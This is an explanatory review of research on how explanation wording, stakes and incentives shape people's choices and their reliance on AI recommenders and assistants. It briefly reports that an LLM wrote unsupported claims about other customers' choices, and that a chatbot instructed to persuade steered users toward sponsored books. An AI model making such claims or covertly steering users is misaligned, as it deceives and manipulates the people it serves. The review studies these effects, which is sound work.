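The claims about other customers may not have been true, because the researchers' prompt gave the language model the participant's preferences and the item's attributes but no records of what anyone else had chosen. The researchers checked the environmental claims and found that the item's credential supported 99% of them, but this check didn't cover the claims about other customers.

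### How the wording changed choices

| Explanation | Chose a greener item | Odds ratio | Plausible range (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | 1 (reference) | |
| Plain disclosure | 54% | 1.08 | 0.66 to 1.77 |
| Positive framing | 69% | 2.39 | 1.43 to 3.99 |
| Social norm | 67% | 1.89 | 1.14 to 3.15 |

When explanations covered only preferences, people chose a greener item about half the time, as they would have by picking at random. Plain disclosure hardly changed this, but positive framing and social norms made greener choices considerably more common.

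The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 51% share of greener choices gives odds of 0.51 ÷ 0.49, or 1.04, and a 69% share gives 0.69 ÷ 0.31, or 2.23. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 2.1. The published odds ratio of 2.39 is slightly higher because the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as age and environmental values.

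The odds ratio of 2.39 here means that people were about 1.35 times as likely to choose a greener item (69 ÷ 51), not 2.39 times. Similarly, the social norm nearly doubled the odds (1.89) but raised the share choosing a greener item by 16 percentage points. Plain disclosure hardly changed the odds (1.08), but the true share with it could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 65%, so a moderate effect remains possible.

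Unlike the preferences-only version, the three versions that mentioned a credential also put a green badge on the greener items. The researchers added the badge because text alone had much weaker effects in a pilot study. The badge can't fully explain the results, because people who saw it with plain disclosure chose much as they would have at random. Framing and social norms also did significantly better than plain disclosure in direct comparisons, where everyone saw the badge. But the badge may have drawn attention to the wording, so the wording might have less effect without it.

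### Comparing the effects for coffee and hotels

Framing and social norms brought the share of greener choices to between 62% and 71% for both products. Halimeh and colleagues used an interaction test to check whether the stakes made a difference. Suppose framing raised greener choices by 20 percentage points for coffee and by 5 for hotels. The 15-point difference would be an interaction between the wording and the product. The test calculates how often chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed if the wording had the same effect for both products. This is better evidence than counting significant results for each product separately, which exaggerated the contrast between films and hotels in the study of tone by Okoso and colleagues.

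The interaction was not significant for choices (p = 0.98, or 0.83 without adjusting for differences between participants). Participants also rated the explanations and their own choices, and the interaction was not significant in any of these five tests. The lowest p-value was 0.11, for satisfaction with the choice. Halimeh and colleagues take these results as evidence that the explanations work the same way at both levels of involvement.

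A p-value of 0.98 means that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference, but they may also be unsurprising if there is a moderate one. It does not mean there is a 98% probability of no difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a p-value can't measure how likely it is that an effect is absent, because researchers calculate it by assuming that the effect is absent.

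Interactions are hard to detect because each is the difference between two uncertain gains. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows that the uncertainty of an interaction is twice that of the average effect in a balanced experiment. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, a study needs 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably. Halimeh and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the effect of wording within each product, not a difference in that effect between products.

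A rough calculation suggests that the test could have missed a large difference between coffee and hotels. For each product, about 67 people saw the preferences-only version and about as many saw positive framing. The standard error of the gain from framing for one product is √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 67 + 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 67), or about 8 points, and for the difference between two such gains it is about 12 points. Even if the observed gains were identical, the true gains could plausibly differ by up to 23 points, more than the average gain of 18.

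If framing really raised greener choices by 27 points for coffee and 9 for hotels, a study of this size would detect the difference about a third of the time. It would probably detect an extreme difference, such as a gain of 36 points for coffee and none for hotels. But *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that interactions are often modest.

Halsey recommends an equivalence test for showing that a difference is too small to matter. Researchers decide what counts as too small, say 10 points, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. For the gain from framing, they would need about 6,000 participants, spread across the same four versions and two products, to have an 80% chance of showing that any effect of the stakes is too small to matter, assuming the stakes actually make no difference.

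### How weighty the hotel choice was

Halimeh and colleagues treated hotels as high involvement because people book them less often, spend more on them and depend on them for a good trip. They asked participants about their environmental values, their knowledge of the product and how often they used it, but not about their involvement, meaning how much the choice mattered to them.

Participants also rated how difficult the choice had been, which gives an indirect check on how seriously they took it. The ratings covered whether they had changed their minds several times or felt overwhelmed, among other things. People choosing hotels found the choice slightly less difficult than people choosing coffee did, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant. There is no sign that participants agonised over the hotels, though this doesn't prove they took the choice lightly,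 because a choice can be both important and easy.

The design also removed much of what makes booking a hotel a serious decision. Nobody spent any money or had to stay in the hotel they chose. The researchers hid prices, real brand names and customer ratings so that these wouldn't influence people's choices. This made it easier to isolate the effect of the wording, but it also hid the cost that helps make hotels a high-involvement product. In both studies, participants chose among four short descriptions of items that suited them about equally well.

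An explanation probably has more influence under these conditions than on a booking site. A traveller might like the idea of a certified hotel but not want to pay €40 more a night for it. Halimeh and colleagues acknowledge that effects may differ when choices have real consequences, and cite evidence that attempts to steer behaviour often have much larger effects in academic studies than when organisations use them at scale.

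The explanations were also always in view, while participants had to click to see a picture or further details. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would open an explanation more often for a hotel than for coffee. The overall effect would also be smaller if some users never opened the explanation. In the experiment with restaurants, tours and rented homes, about 60% of people opened the explanation. If wording that raises greener choices by 18 percentage points reached only 60% of users and didn't affect the rest, the overall rise would be about 11 points. If it reached only 9.8%, the share who viewed any reasons on the Blendle news service, the rise would be less than 2 points.

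The environmental credentials also differed. Most people can picture recyclable packaging, but they may not know what a hotel had to do to earn a certificate. If a certificate is less persuasive than packaging but people read hotel explanations more carefully, the two differences could cancel out and make the effects look equal.

### Choosing a book to keep

Wording can also influence choices that have a real outcome. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

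This 34-point difference is nearly twice the gain from framing in the coffee and hotel studies, although a chatbot conversation allows far more persuasion than a two-sentence explanation. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, there was no reason to expect them to suit people better than the others.

Participants made a real choice, but little was at stake. They could keep the book they had chosen or take one dollar instead, and only 30% to 39% kept it, depending on the group, so most evidently valued it at less than a dollar. The experiment shows that persuasive wording can work outside hypothetical purchases, but it doesn't show that the wording works equally well when people have a lot to lose.

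Persuasion didn't significantly change how many people kept their book. Those who used the chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them.

### Liking an explanation and acting on it

People's questionnaire ratings of an explanation can also be a poor guide to how it affects their choices. In the coffee and hotel studies, participants rated how much the explanations had helped them choose. Compared with the preferences-only version, plain disclosure raised this rating by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, almost as much as framing (0.50). But framing changed people's choices considerably, while plain disclosure hardly changed them.

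Plain disclosure may still have helped people choose. Suppose it leads ten people who care about packaging to switch to a greener coffee, and ten others to switch away because they suspect the packaging makes it more expensive. All twenty have made a choice that fits their views better, but the share of greener choices hasn't changed. This share measures persuasiveness, so it can stay the same even when effectiveness improves. Halimeh and colleagues adjusted for people's environmental values but didn't report whether disclosure helped them act on those values.

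Framing also made the choice feel 0.84 points easier, while plain disclosure had no significant effect on difficulty. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that framing gave people a simple way to decide between equally suitable options. If so, framing might have less influence on someone who already strongly prefers one hotel.

Asking people which explanations persuade them can give different results again. In *Less is More*, Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024) asked 158 people, mostly students, to rank six explanations that encouraged a more sustainable or healthier choice. Each person judged explanations for books (low involvement), food (in between) or cars (high involvement). The explanations used different appeals, such as expert opinion or the behaviour of other customers. The table shows the average persuasiveness ranking for three of the explanations, where 6 is the highest possible.

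| Appeal | Books | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (what experts think) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| Reciprocity (something in return) | 4.40 | 3.72 | 3.38 |
| Social proof (what most customers do) | 3.15 | 2.80 | 2.78 |

Authority ranked first for food and cars, and Tran and colleagues suggest that people give particular weight to experts in more important choices. But authority also did well for books, and its rankings didn't differ significantly between the three products. Of the six appeals, only reciprocity differed significantly in persuasiveness between products. The reciprocity appeal was a 25% voucher for books and the prospect of better cities for future generations for cars. The voucher seems a more likely reason for the difference than the stakes.

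The appeals also differed in how much information they contained. The authority explanation for cars mentioned carbon emissions and parking problems, while the social proof explanation said only that most customers in a similar position often switched to a smaller model. Participants may have been responding to these reasons more than to the experts.

Social proof ranked lowest for food and cars, although a similar appeal raised greener choices by 16 points in the coffee and hotel studies. People may not realise how much other people's behaviour influences them. But the lowest-ranked of six explanations can still be persuasive, and giving up a large car is more demanding than choosing between four equally suitable coffees.

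An explanation that changes what people do doesn't necessarily help them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Because each question had a right answer, the researchers could tell whether the explanations improved people's decisions.

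People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but no kind of explanation made their answers significantly more accurate. A further analysis suggested that this was because people given explanations also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Extremely persuasive language didn't increase reliance further and may have put some people off. Participants received a flat fee of $5, so they had no financial reason to check a convincing explanation carefully.

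## From photo albums to parole: how important people say explanations are

The experiments with coffee, hotels and rented homes found no clear sign that people respond to explanations differently when more is at stake. But when researchers ask people how important explanations are, the stakes make a large difference. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, covering uses of AI from sorting photos to reviewing parole.

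Their questions were about whether an AI is explainable, meaning that its decisions can be explained in non-technical terms. Explainability is a property of a system, whereas an explanation on a shopping site is a statement that a user reads. Someone may think it vital that an expert could explain a parole decision without wanting to read the explanation themselves.

### Rating twenty uses of AI

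In the first study, 170 Americans each read short descriptions of twenty uses of AI. They rated how important it was for each AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

Half the participants read about an AI that made a recommendation, such as a possible diagnosis for a doctor to consider. The other half read about an AI that made the decision for the doctor. The median rating was 4 in both groups, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

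Ratings rose with the stakes, but two of the researchers had classified the stakes themselves after collecting the answers. For the next two studies, they asked nine people who didn't know the hypotheses to classify the stakes. The researchers also recruited samples of 258 people in the United States and 246 in the United Kingdom that matched the national populations in age, sex and ethnicity, and replaced "explainable" with "understandable".

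The results hardly differed between the countries. Compared with low-stakes uses, ratings were about 0.9 points higher for medium-stakes uses and 1.5 points higher for high-stakes ones. The 1.5-point difference is more than a third of the scale's range, and much larger than the difference critical situations made in Lim and Dey's scenarios.

However, parole and photo albums differ in more than their stakes. Anyone can see that a picture is in the wrong album, but a prisoner can't easily tell whether an AI has misjudged them. Many high-stakes uses also involved sharing out something scarce, such as medical treatment, and people may want reasons for such decisions because they care about fairness.

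### A mild flu and a deadly one

To isolate the effect of the stakes, Nussberger and colleagues varied them within the same use of AI. In one example, an AI decides whether a citizen gets a flu vaccine. The flu is either mild or deadly, and the vaccine is either abundant or very scarce, which makes four versions. The other examples are sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving standby passengers seats on a flight.

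The 84 participants rated all four versions of all five examples. High stakes raised the importance of explainability by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The two effects added together, so scarcity mattered about as much when the flu was mild as when it was deadly. The pattern was the same in all five examples.

This is good evidence that higher stakes cause people to rate explainability as more important, because nothing else in the story changed. The size of the effect is less certain, because participants saw the mild flu and the deadly one in the same session. That made the difference obvious and may have encouraged them to rate the two differently. People using a recommender, to find a flat for example, don't usually compare a high-stakes choice with a low-stakes one.

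For a more recent survey in *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their own examples of low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI and analysed the answers of 142 people. For low stakes, more people mentioned "movie" and "restaurant" than any other words, and both are typical subjects for recommenders. For high stakes, the most common word was "medical".

Participants then rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI. A clear explanation scored 0.80 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones (plausible range 0.57 to 1.05). This is close to the effect in the vaccine experiment. However, here too the same people answered both questions, and the explanation was about how the AI would make decisions in general.

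### When an explanation costs accuracy

These ratings don't take into account that an explainable model may be less accurate. A simple model might predict someone's health from their age, weight and gender, and a doctor could explain the prediction in a sentence. A more complex model might combine hundreds of measurements and predict better, but in a way nobody can follow. Designers sometimes have to choose between the two, although a simple model can be just as accurate.

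Nussberger and colleagues first checked whether people care less about explainability when an AI is more accurate. They asked 261 people to rate how important explainability was for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.7 out of 5. People apparently value explanations for more than protection against a bad system.

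In the next study, 112 participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for the same five examples, again with high and low stakes and with abundant and scarce resources.

On average, people favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. In a larger study, each of 1,344 people saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, so they couldn't compare versions. The effects went in the same direction but were smaller. In a further experiment, participants weren't told that the stakes and scarcity could vary, and only the effect of the stakes remained significant.

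People preferred accuracy to explainability, but only mildly. In both main studies, the average answer was only 0.3 to 0.4 from the middle of the slider, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, inferred from the published statistics. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60% would be on the accuracy side. In the larger study, that share would be roughly 55% with low stakes and 63% with high stakes.

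The slider may also have favoured accuracy. An AI that is never right is useless however explainable it is, so few people would want to move the slider far towards explainability. Nussberger and colleagues point out that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may also have biased the results.

That wording may not have mattered much. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 people chose between more accurate and more transparent systems from the point of view of an organisation that would use them. Describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate did not affect their choices.

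### Why the two results are compatible

High stakes make people value explainability more, but also make them more willing to give it up for accuracy. These results can both occur if the value people place on accuracy rises faster with the stakes than the value they place on explainability. The ratings measure how much people value explainability when accuracy is fixed, while the slider measures how much they value it compared with accuracy.

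Suppose someone would pay €1 for an explanation of a restaurant recommendation and €2 for a more accurate one. For a medical diagnosis, the same person would pay €100 for an explanation and €500 for more accuracy. The explanation is worth a hundred times more to them in the medical case, but they would pay five times as much for accuracy as for an explanation, compared with twice as much for the restaurant.

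In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, people rated both clear explanations and high accuracy as more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, by 0.80 and 0.65 points respectively. People may have rated accuracy so highly for low-stakes uses that its rating had little room to rise, so this small difference doesn't mean that explanations gained more value.

Ratings of importance are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. A designer who reads only the vaccine ratings might choose a simpler, less accurate system for the most serious decisions, where people are least inclined to want one.

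### Two juries in England

The kind of decision can matter more than its stakes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss a policy question before voting. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, had 18 members each and spent five days considering whether AI systems should give explanations even if that made them less accurate.

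The jurors compared three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. The second was as accurate as the expert and partly explained its decisions. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The jurors chose one system for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and assessing offenders.

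| Purpose | Most accurate, no explanation | Expert-level, partial explanation | Least accurate, full explanation | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 86% | 14% | 0% | 28% |
| Kidney matching | 92% | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| Recruitment | 25% | 56% | 19% | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 22% | 36% | 42% | 72% |

Far fewer jurors thought an explanation was important for a stroke diagnosis than for a job application, although the stakes are at least as high because a missed stroke can kill someone. In the vaccine experiment, by contrast, people rated explainability as more important for allocating vaccines than for hiring.

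For the medical decisions, jurors cared most about saving lives, and they had heard that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. In one discussion, they compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For hiring, they thought applicants could use an explanation to improve their next application, and they doubted that there was a single best person for a job, which made accuracy less important. For criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

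So jurors valued explanations partly for what someone could do with them. The ICO (2019), the UK data protection regulator that helped fund the juries, also concluded from research with the public and industry that context affects how important explanations are and what they are for.

The juries were small, and the evidence they heard differed between purposes. For healthcare, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney. For recruitment and criminal justice, they were people who would use the systems, not applicants or suspects. This may have made accuracy seem more urgent in healthcare. But Hunsicker and colleagues also found that people favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law, so the witnesses probably don't explain the whole difference.

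### Choosing between whole systems

Other recent studies suggest that the trade-off depends on how much accuracy people would have to give up. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six ways. They estimated from these choices that explainability carried 28% of the weight in people's decisions and the quality of the AI's suggestions only about 9%.

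Every system in the Singapore study was at least as good as a doctor, so choosing an explainable one never meant accepting worse advice than usual. The jurors, who seemed to reach the opposite verdict on healthcare, could get a full explanation only from a system that performed worse than an expert. People may insist on accuracy until a system is good enough, and then care more about understanding it.

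The hospital systems also differed in whether they handled only minor illnesses or severe ones too. This feature carried about 11% of the weight in people's choice of system, but that doesn't show whether they wanted explanations more when the illness was serious.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used the same method with 1,919 American job seekers, who chose between systems that might judge their applications. They were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered a meaningful explanation, about 29 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%, and 27 points more likely if a human was involved in the decision.

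Job seekers valued an explanation about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. This fits the finding that people rate explainability as important even for very accurate models. If applicants wanted explanations mainly to spot errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. Perhaps they also see an explanation as a sign of respect. But a higher error rate did not raise the stakes, since losing the job would matter equally in every version.

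When people aren't told how much accuracy would be lost by requiring an explanation, they can seem to want one almost regardless of the loss. *How do people feel about AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents about automated decisions. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, and 62% thought decisions should always come with an explanation. The 62% appears to include the 37% who wanted humans to make the decisions, so perhaps only a quarter wanted AI decisions that are always explained.

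### What applies to shopping

People say explanations matter more when the stakes are higher, and this is the finding most likely to apply to recommenders. It holds in two countries, across many uses of AI and within single examples. So of the three versions of the claim about weightier choices, the one about stated need has good support. A survey would probably find that people say explanations are more important when choosing a home than when choosing a film.

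The reasons behind these answers may not apply to recommender systems, though. A prisoner can't turn down a parole decision and a citizen can't overrule the AI that allocates vaccines, so an explanation may be their only way to check that the decision was fair, whereas someone who dislikes a recommended flat can ignore it. Job seekers also gave great weight to having a human involved in the decision, but on a shopping site the user already makes the decision.

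The similar ratings for AI that decides and AI that recommends provide little evidence about whether the freedom to refuse matters to people who receive a recommendation themselves. In examples such as the diagnosis, the recommendation went to a doctor and not to the patient.

Recommending a film to one viewer also takes nothing away from another, so fairness is rarely a reason to want an explanation. Rented homes are a partial exception, because a landlord might use an AI to choose among applicants. The AI would then be making a decision about the applicant, whose need for an explanation would be more like a job seeker's.

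Shoppers can sometimes get an explanation without giving up accuracy. Adding a post-hoc explanation, like those in the experiment with restaurants, tours and homes, doesn't make the recommendation any worse, but it takes time to read and may misdescribe how the system works.

The jurors' interest in what people could do with an explanation is easier to apply. A tenant who learns that no central flat with two bedrooms costs less than €900 can raise their budget or look further out, much as a job applicant who learns why they were rejected can improve their CV.

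When money depends on the decision, people may want explanations less than their ratings suggest. In research by the economist Alex Chan, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, people were happy to use an AI's predictions but much less eager to see the reasons for them.

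## Loans and mazes: what people do when money depends on the decision

People may say that explanations matter more when the stakes are higher and still avoid them when their own money is involved. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private US lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. An AI helped them by predicting who would default. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the predictions but more likely to turn down an explanation of them.

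### Two borrowers and an optional explanation

Each participant read about two unemployed borrowers, whose profiles included their race, gender and income. The AI rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Under Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could approve loans for both borrowers or for only one. If the researchers randomly selected a participant's response, it alone would determine what the lender did. Any one response was unlikely to be selected, but it could matter a great deal to a borrower if it was.

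Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people online and assign half to a fixed bonus of $0.50 and half to a bonus of $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Most could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and about a quarter first chose whether to see the rating at all.

The experiment also varied what people expected to learn. Some participants read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some read that it might use demographic ones, and others got no hint. In another version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even.

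The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that about 80% of participants asked for the AI's prediction, but only about 45% asked for an explanation. When a hint drew attention to race and gender, people whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with a fixed bonus. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, puts the gap at 8.8 points.

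The bonus accounts for only a small part of the lack of interest. If 55% of people skipped the explanation and the two pay groups differed by 9 or 10 points, roughly half of those with a fixed bonus must have skipped it too.

### Why people looked away

An explanation could reveal that the AI had rated a borrower as riskier partly because she was a woman or wasn't white. Participants who knew this had to choose between following a discriminatory recommendation and risking their bonus. Participants could avoid that choice by following the recommendation without looking at the explanation. Chan describes the results as consistent with "willful ignorance".

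The gap between the pay groups almost vanished when the profiles contained phone numbers instead of race and gender, and it faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. This makes it less likely that people paid for repayment skipped explanations simply because they felt the risk rating was all they needed. If that had been the reason, they should also have skipped explanations more often when the profiles contained phone numbers.

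The explanations people avoided could have changed their decisions. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people who saw evidence of discrimination still didn't make this change.

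In a further part of the experiment, participants could penalize others by paying a cent for every dollar they took from another person's bonus. They took an average of 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the rating.

The version with phone numbers is the closest to an ordinary purchase, because the explanation contained nothing uncomfortable. In that version, people with a bonus at stake skipped the explanation about as often as people without one. This fits the similar opening rates for restaurants and rented homes, although a one-dollar bonus is a weak test of what people do when they could lose a lot. The borrowers' stakes were also the same in both groups, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a decision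 matters more to someone else.

The participants were not professional lenders, who might feel more responsible for their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. An employer's instructions may therefore matter as well as its financial incentives.

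### When new information makes an explanation more valuable

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Chan planned to have 1,000 to 1,600 people guess whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, with the option of buying an explanation of the AI's prediction. Participants stated the most they would pay, and bought the explanation only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that. They had no reason to lie, because their answer couldn't affect the price.

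In one case, the AI labelled a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had studied full-time for a professional certificate during those two years. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, although this information should have made the explanation more valuable to them.

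A simplified example shows why it should have risen. Suppose a correct guess earns $1, and the AI's label is equally likely to be due to the employment gap or to large debts. A participant who assumes the borrower was fired expects an 80% chance of default in both cases. They will guess "default" whatever the explanation is, so the explanation is worth nothing to them.

The news about the certificate changes the chance of default only if the AI based its label on the gap. In that case, the AI mistook a period of study for a bad sign, and the borrower might have an 80% chance of repaying. If the AI based the label on debts, the chance of default is still 80%.

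| After learning about the certificate | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shows the gap was the reason | Repaid | 80% |
| Explanation shows debts were the reason | Defaulted | 80% |
| No explanation | Either | 50% |

Without the explanation, the participant can't tell which case applies. Guessing "repaid" is right 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other, or 50% on average. The explanation raises expected earnings from 50 cents to 80 cents, so it is worth up to 30 cents.

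To see this, people have to imagine each possible explanation and work out what they would do after reading it, which economists call contingent reasoning. When Chan guided participants through this reasoning, the amount they would pay rose by 23.7%, so they could evidently follow it but hadn't done it unprompted. Perhaps the news about the certificate already felt like an answer, so a further explanation seemed unnecessary.

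Users of recommenders might make the same mistake. A viewer whose nephew chose last month's action films may not think to check whether those films caused an unsuitable recommendation. Chan didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a low opening rate as proof that an explanation is useless.

### Checking an AI's route through a maze

People may also skip an explanation, or ignore one they are shown, because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against its benefits. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's incorrect suggestions that people accepted.

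In five studies, participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

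The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that an explanation saves hardly any effort in a small maze because the maze is so easy to solve. In a large one, tracing a line is much easier than searching for the way out.

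The format of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted more wrong suggestions, apparently because they had to match each word to a step in the maze. The written directions did no better than no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong suggestion.

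Another study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants could solve a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, as 100 credits were worth at most ten cents. Still, people valued explanations more when they saved more work, whereas Chan's participants valued an explanation less when it became more useful. The maze participants had practised with the explanations and could feel the effort saved, while Chan's had to imagine what an explanation would let them do.

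### Whether higher pay makes people more careful

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether money affected overreliance by having 114 people solve large mazes. Correct answers paid one cent each in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half of the participants saw highlighted paths throughout. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher.

The published estimate of this effect is 0.93, apparently in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high when the pay was one cent as when it was 50. On the same scale, removing the highlighted path made the odds about 12 times as high (an estimate of 2.47). The highlighted path, an explanation that was easy to check, therefore reduced mistakes more than a fiftyfold increase in pay did.

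However, the drop in overreliance at higher pay doesn't show that people used the explanations more. They may have searched the maze more carefully themselves, as people without a highlighted path had to. If higher pay led people to check the explanations, it might have reduced overreliance more in the group that had them, but the researchers report only the overall effect of pay. A difference between the groups would also have been hard to detect, because each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate of pay.

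Money also reduced people's use of bad advice in experiments without explanations. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI almost always got wrong. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost.

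With money at stake, participants asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when no money was at stake. In a later experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. With money at stake, the share of questions they answered correctly rose from 10% to 17% in the first experiment and from 11% to 16% in the second. Participants with money at stake but no access to the AI got 33% and 27% right. Money made people somewhat more careful, but they still asked for advice on at least three-quarters of the questions and would have done better without it.

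An experiment by Shaw and Nave found a larger effect. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people rejected 42% of an assistant's faulty advice when they could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. Without the bonus and feedback, they rejected 20%. The feedback may explain much of the difference, because people who keep finding out that the assistant was wrong have good reason to doubt it. Shoppers rarely get such quick feedback on an expensive purchase.

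Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite effect on overreliance. Fifty-two participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures with an AI's help. One group read that the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and they could earn £4.50. The second group took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

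Johnson suggests that people who found it hard to verify their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure. The group offered the larger bonus also needed 90% accuracy to keep all of it, while the other group needed only 75%, and a target that seems out of reach could itself make people rely on the AI. Both groups typically gave the task the highest possible rating for importance, so it isn't clear that the larger bonus made the stakes feel higher. The study is small, but it shows why longer decision times aren't enough to establish that people are deciding better.

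Paying for correct answers also leaves people with a reason to defer to the AI, since accepting a correct suggestion earns as much as working out the answer and takes less effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to change this with 180 people who identified objects in distorted images. Offering a bonus for solving an image alone, but only when the AI was unsure, reduced overreliance and improved results. When every image carried the bonus, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

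### How a purchase differs

In Chan's main experiment, the consequences fell mostly on the borrowers, and participants could profit from not knowing how the AI had treated those borrowers. Someone buying a camera seldom has this motive to avoid an explanation, because if the shop recommends the wrong model for a bad reason, the buyer loses by not finding out.

Buyers may have other reasons to avoid an explanation. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), a paper that applies the psychology of information-seeking to AI, argues that people judge an explanation's usefulness partly by how they expect it to make them feel and whether they think it will change what they do. Someone who has fallen in love with a flat may not want to read that it exceeds their budget. In that case, higher stakes could make the explanation less welcome, because the disappointment would be greater.

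The mazes differ from a purchase because each has one correct exit, and a path through a wall is plainly wrong. A tenant can check the claim that a flat is within a kilometre of the centre, but no explanation can prove that they will enjoy living there. The maze results are therefore most relevant to explanations that make claims a user can quickly check, and less relevant to those that appeal to taste.

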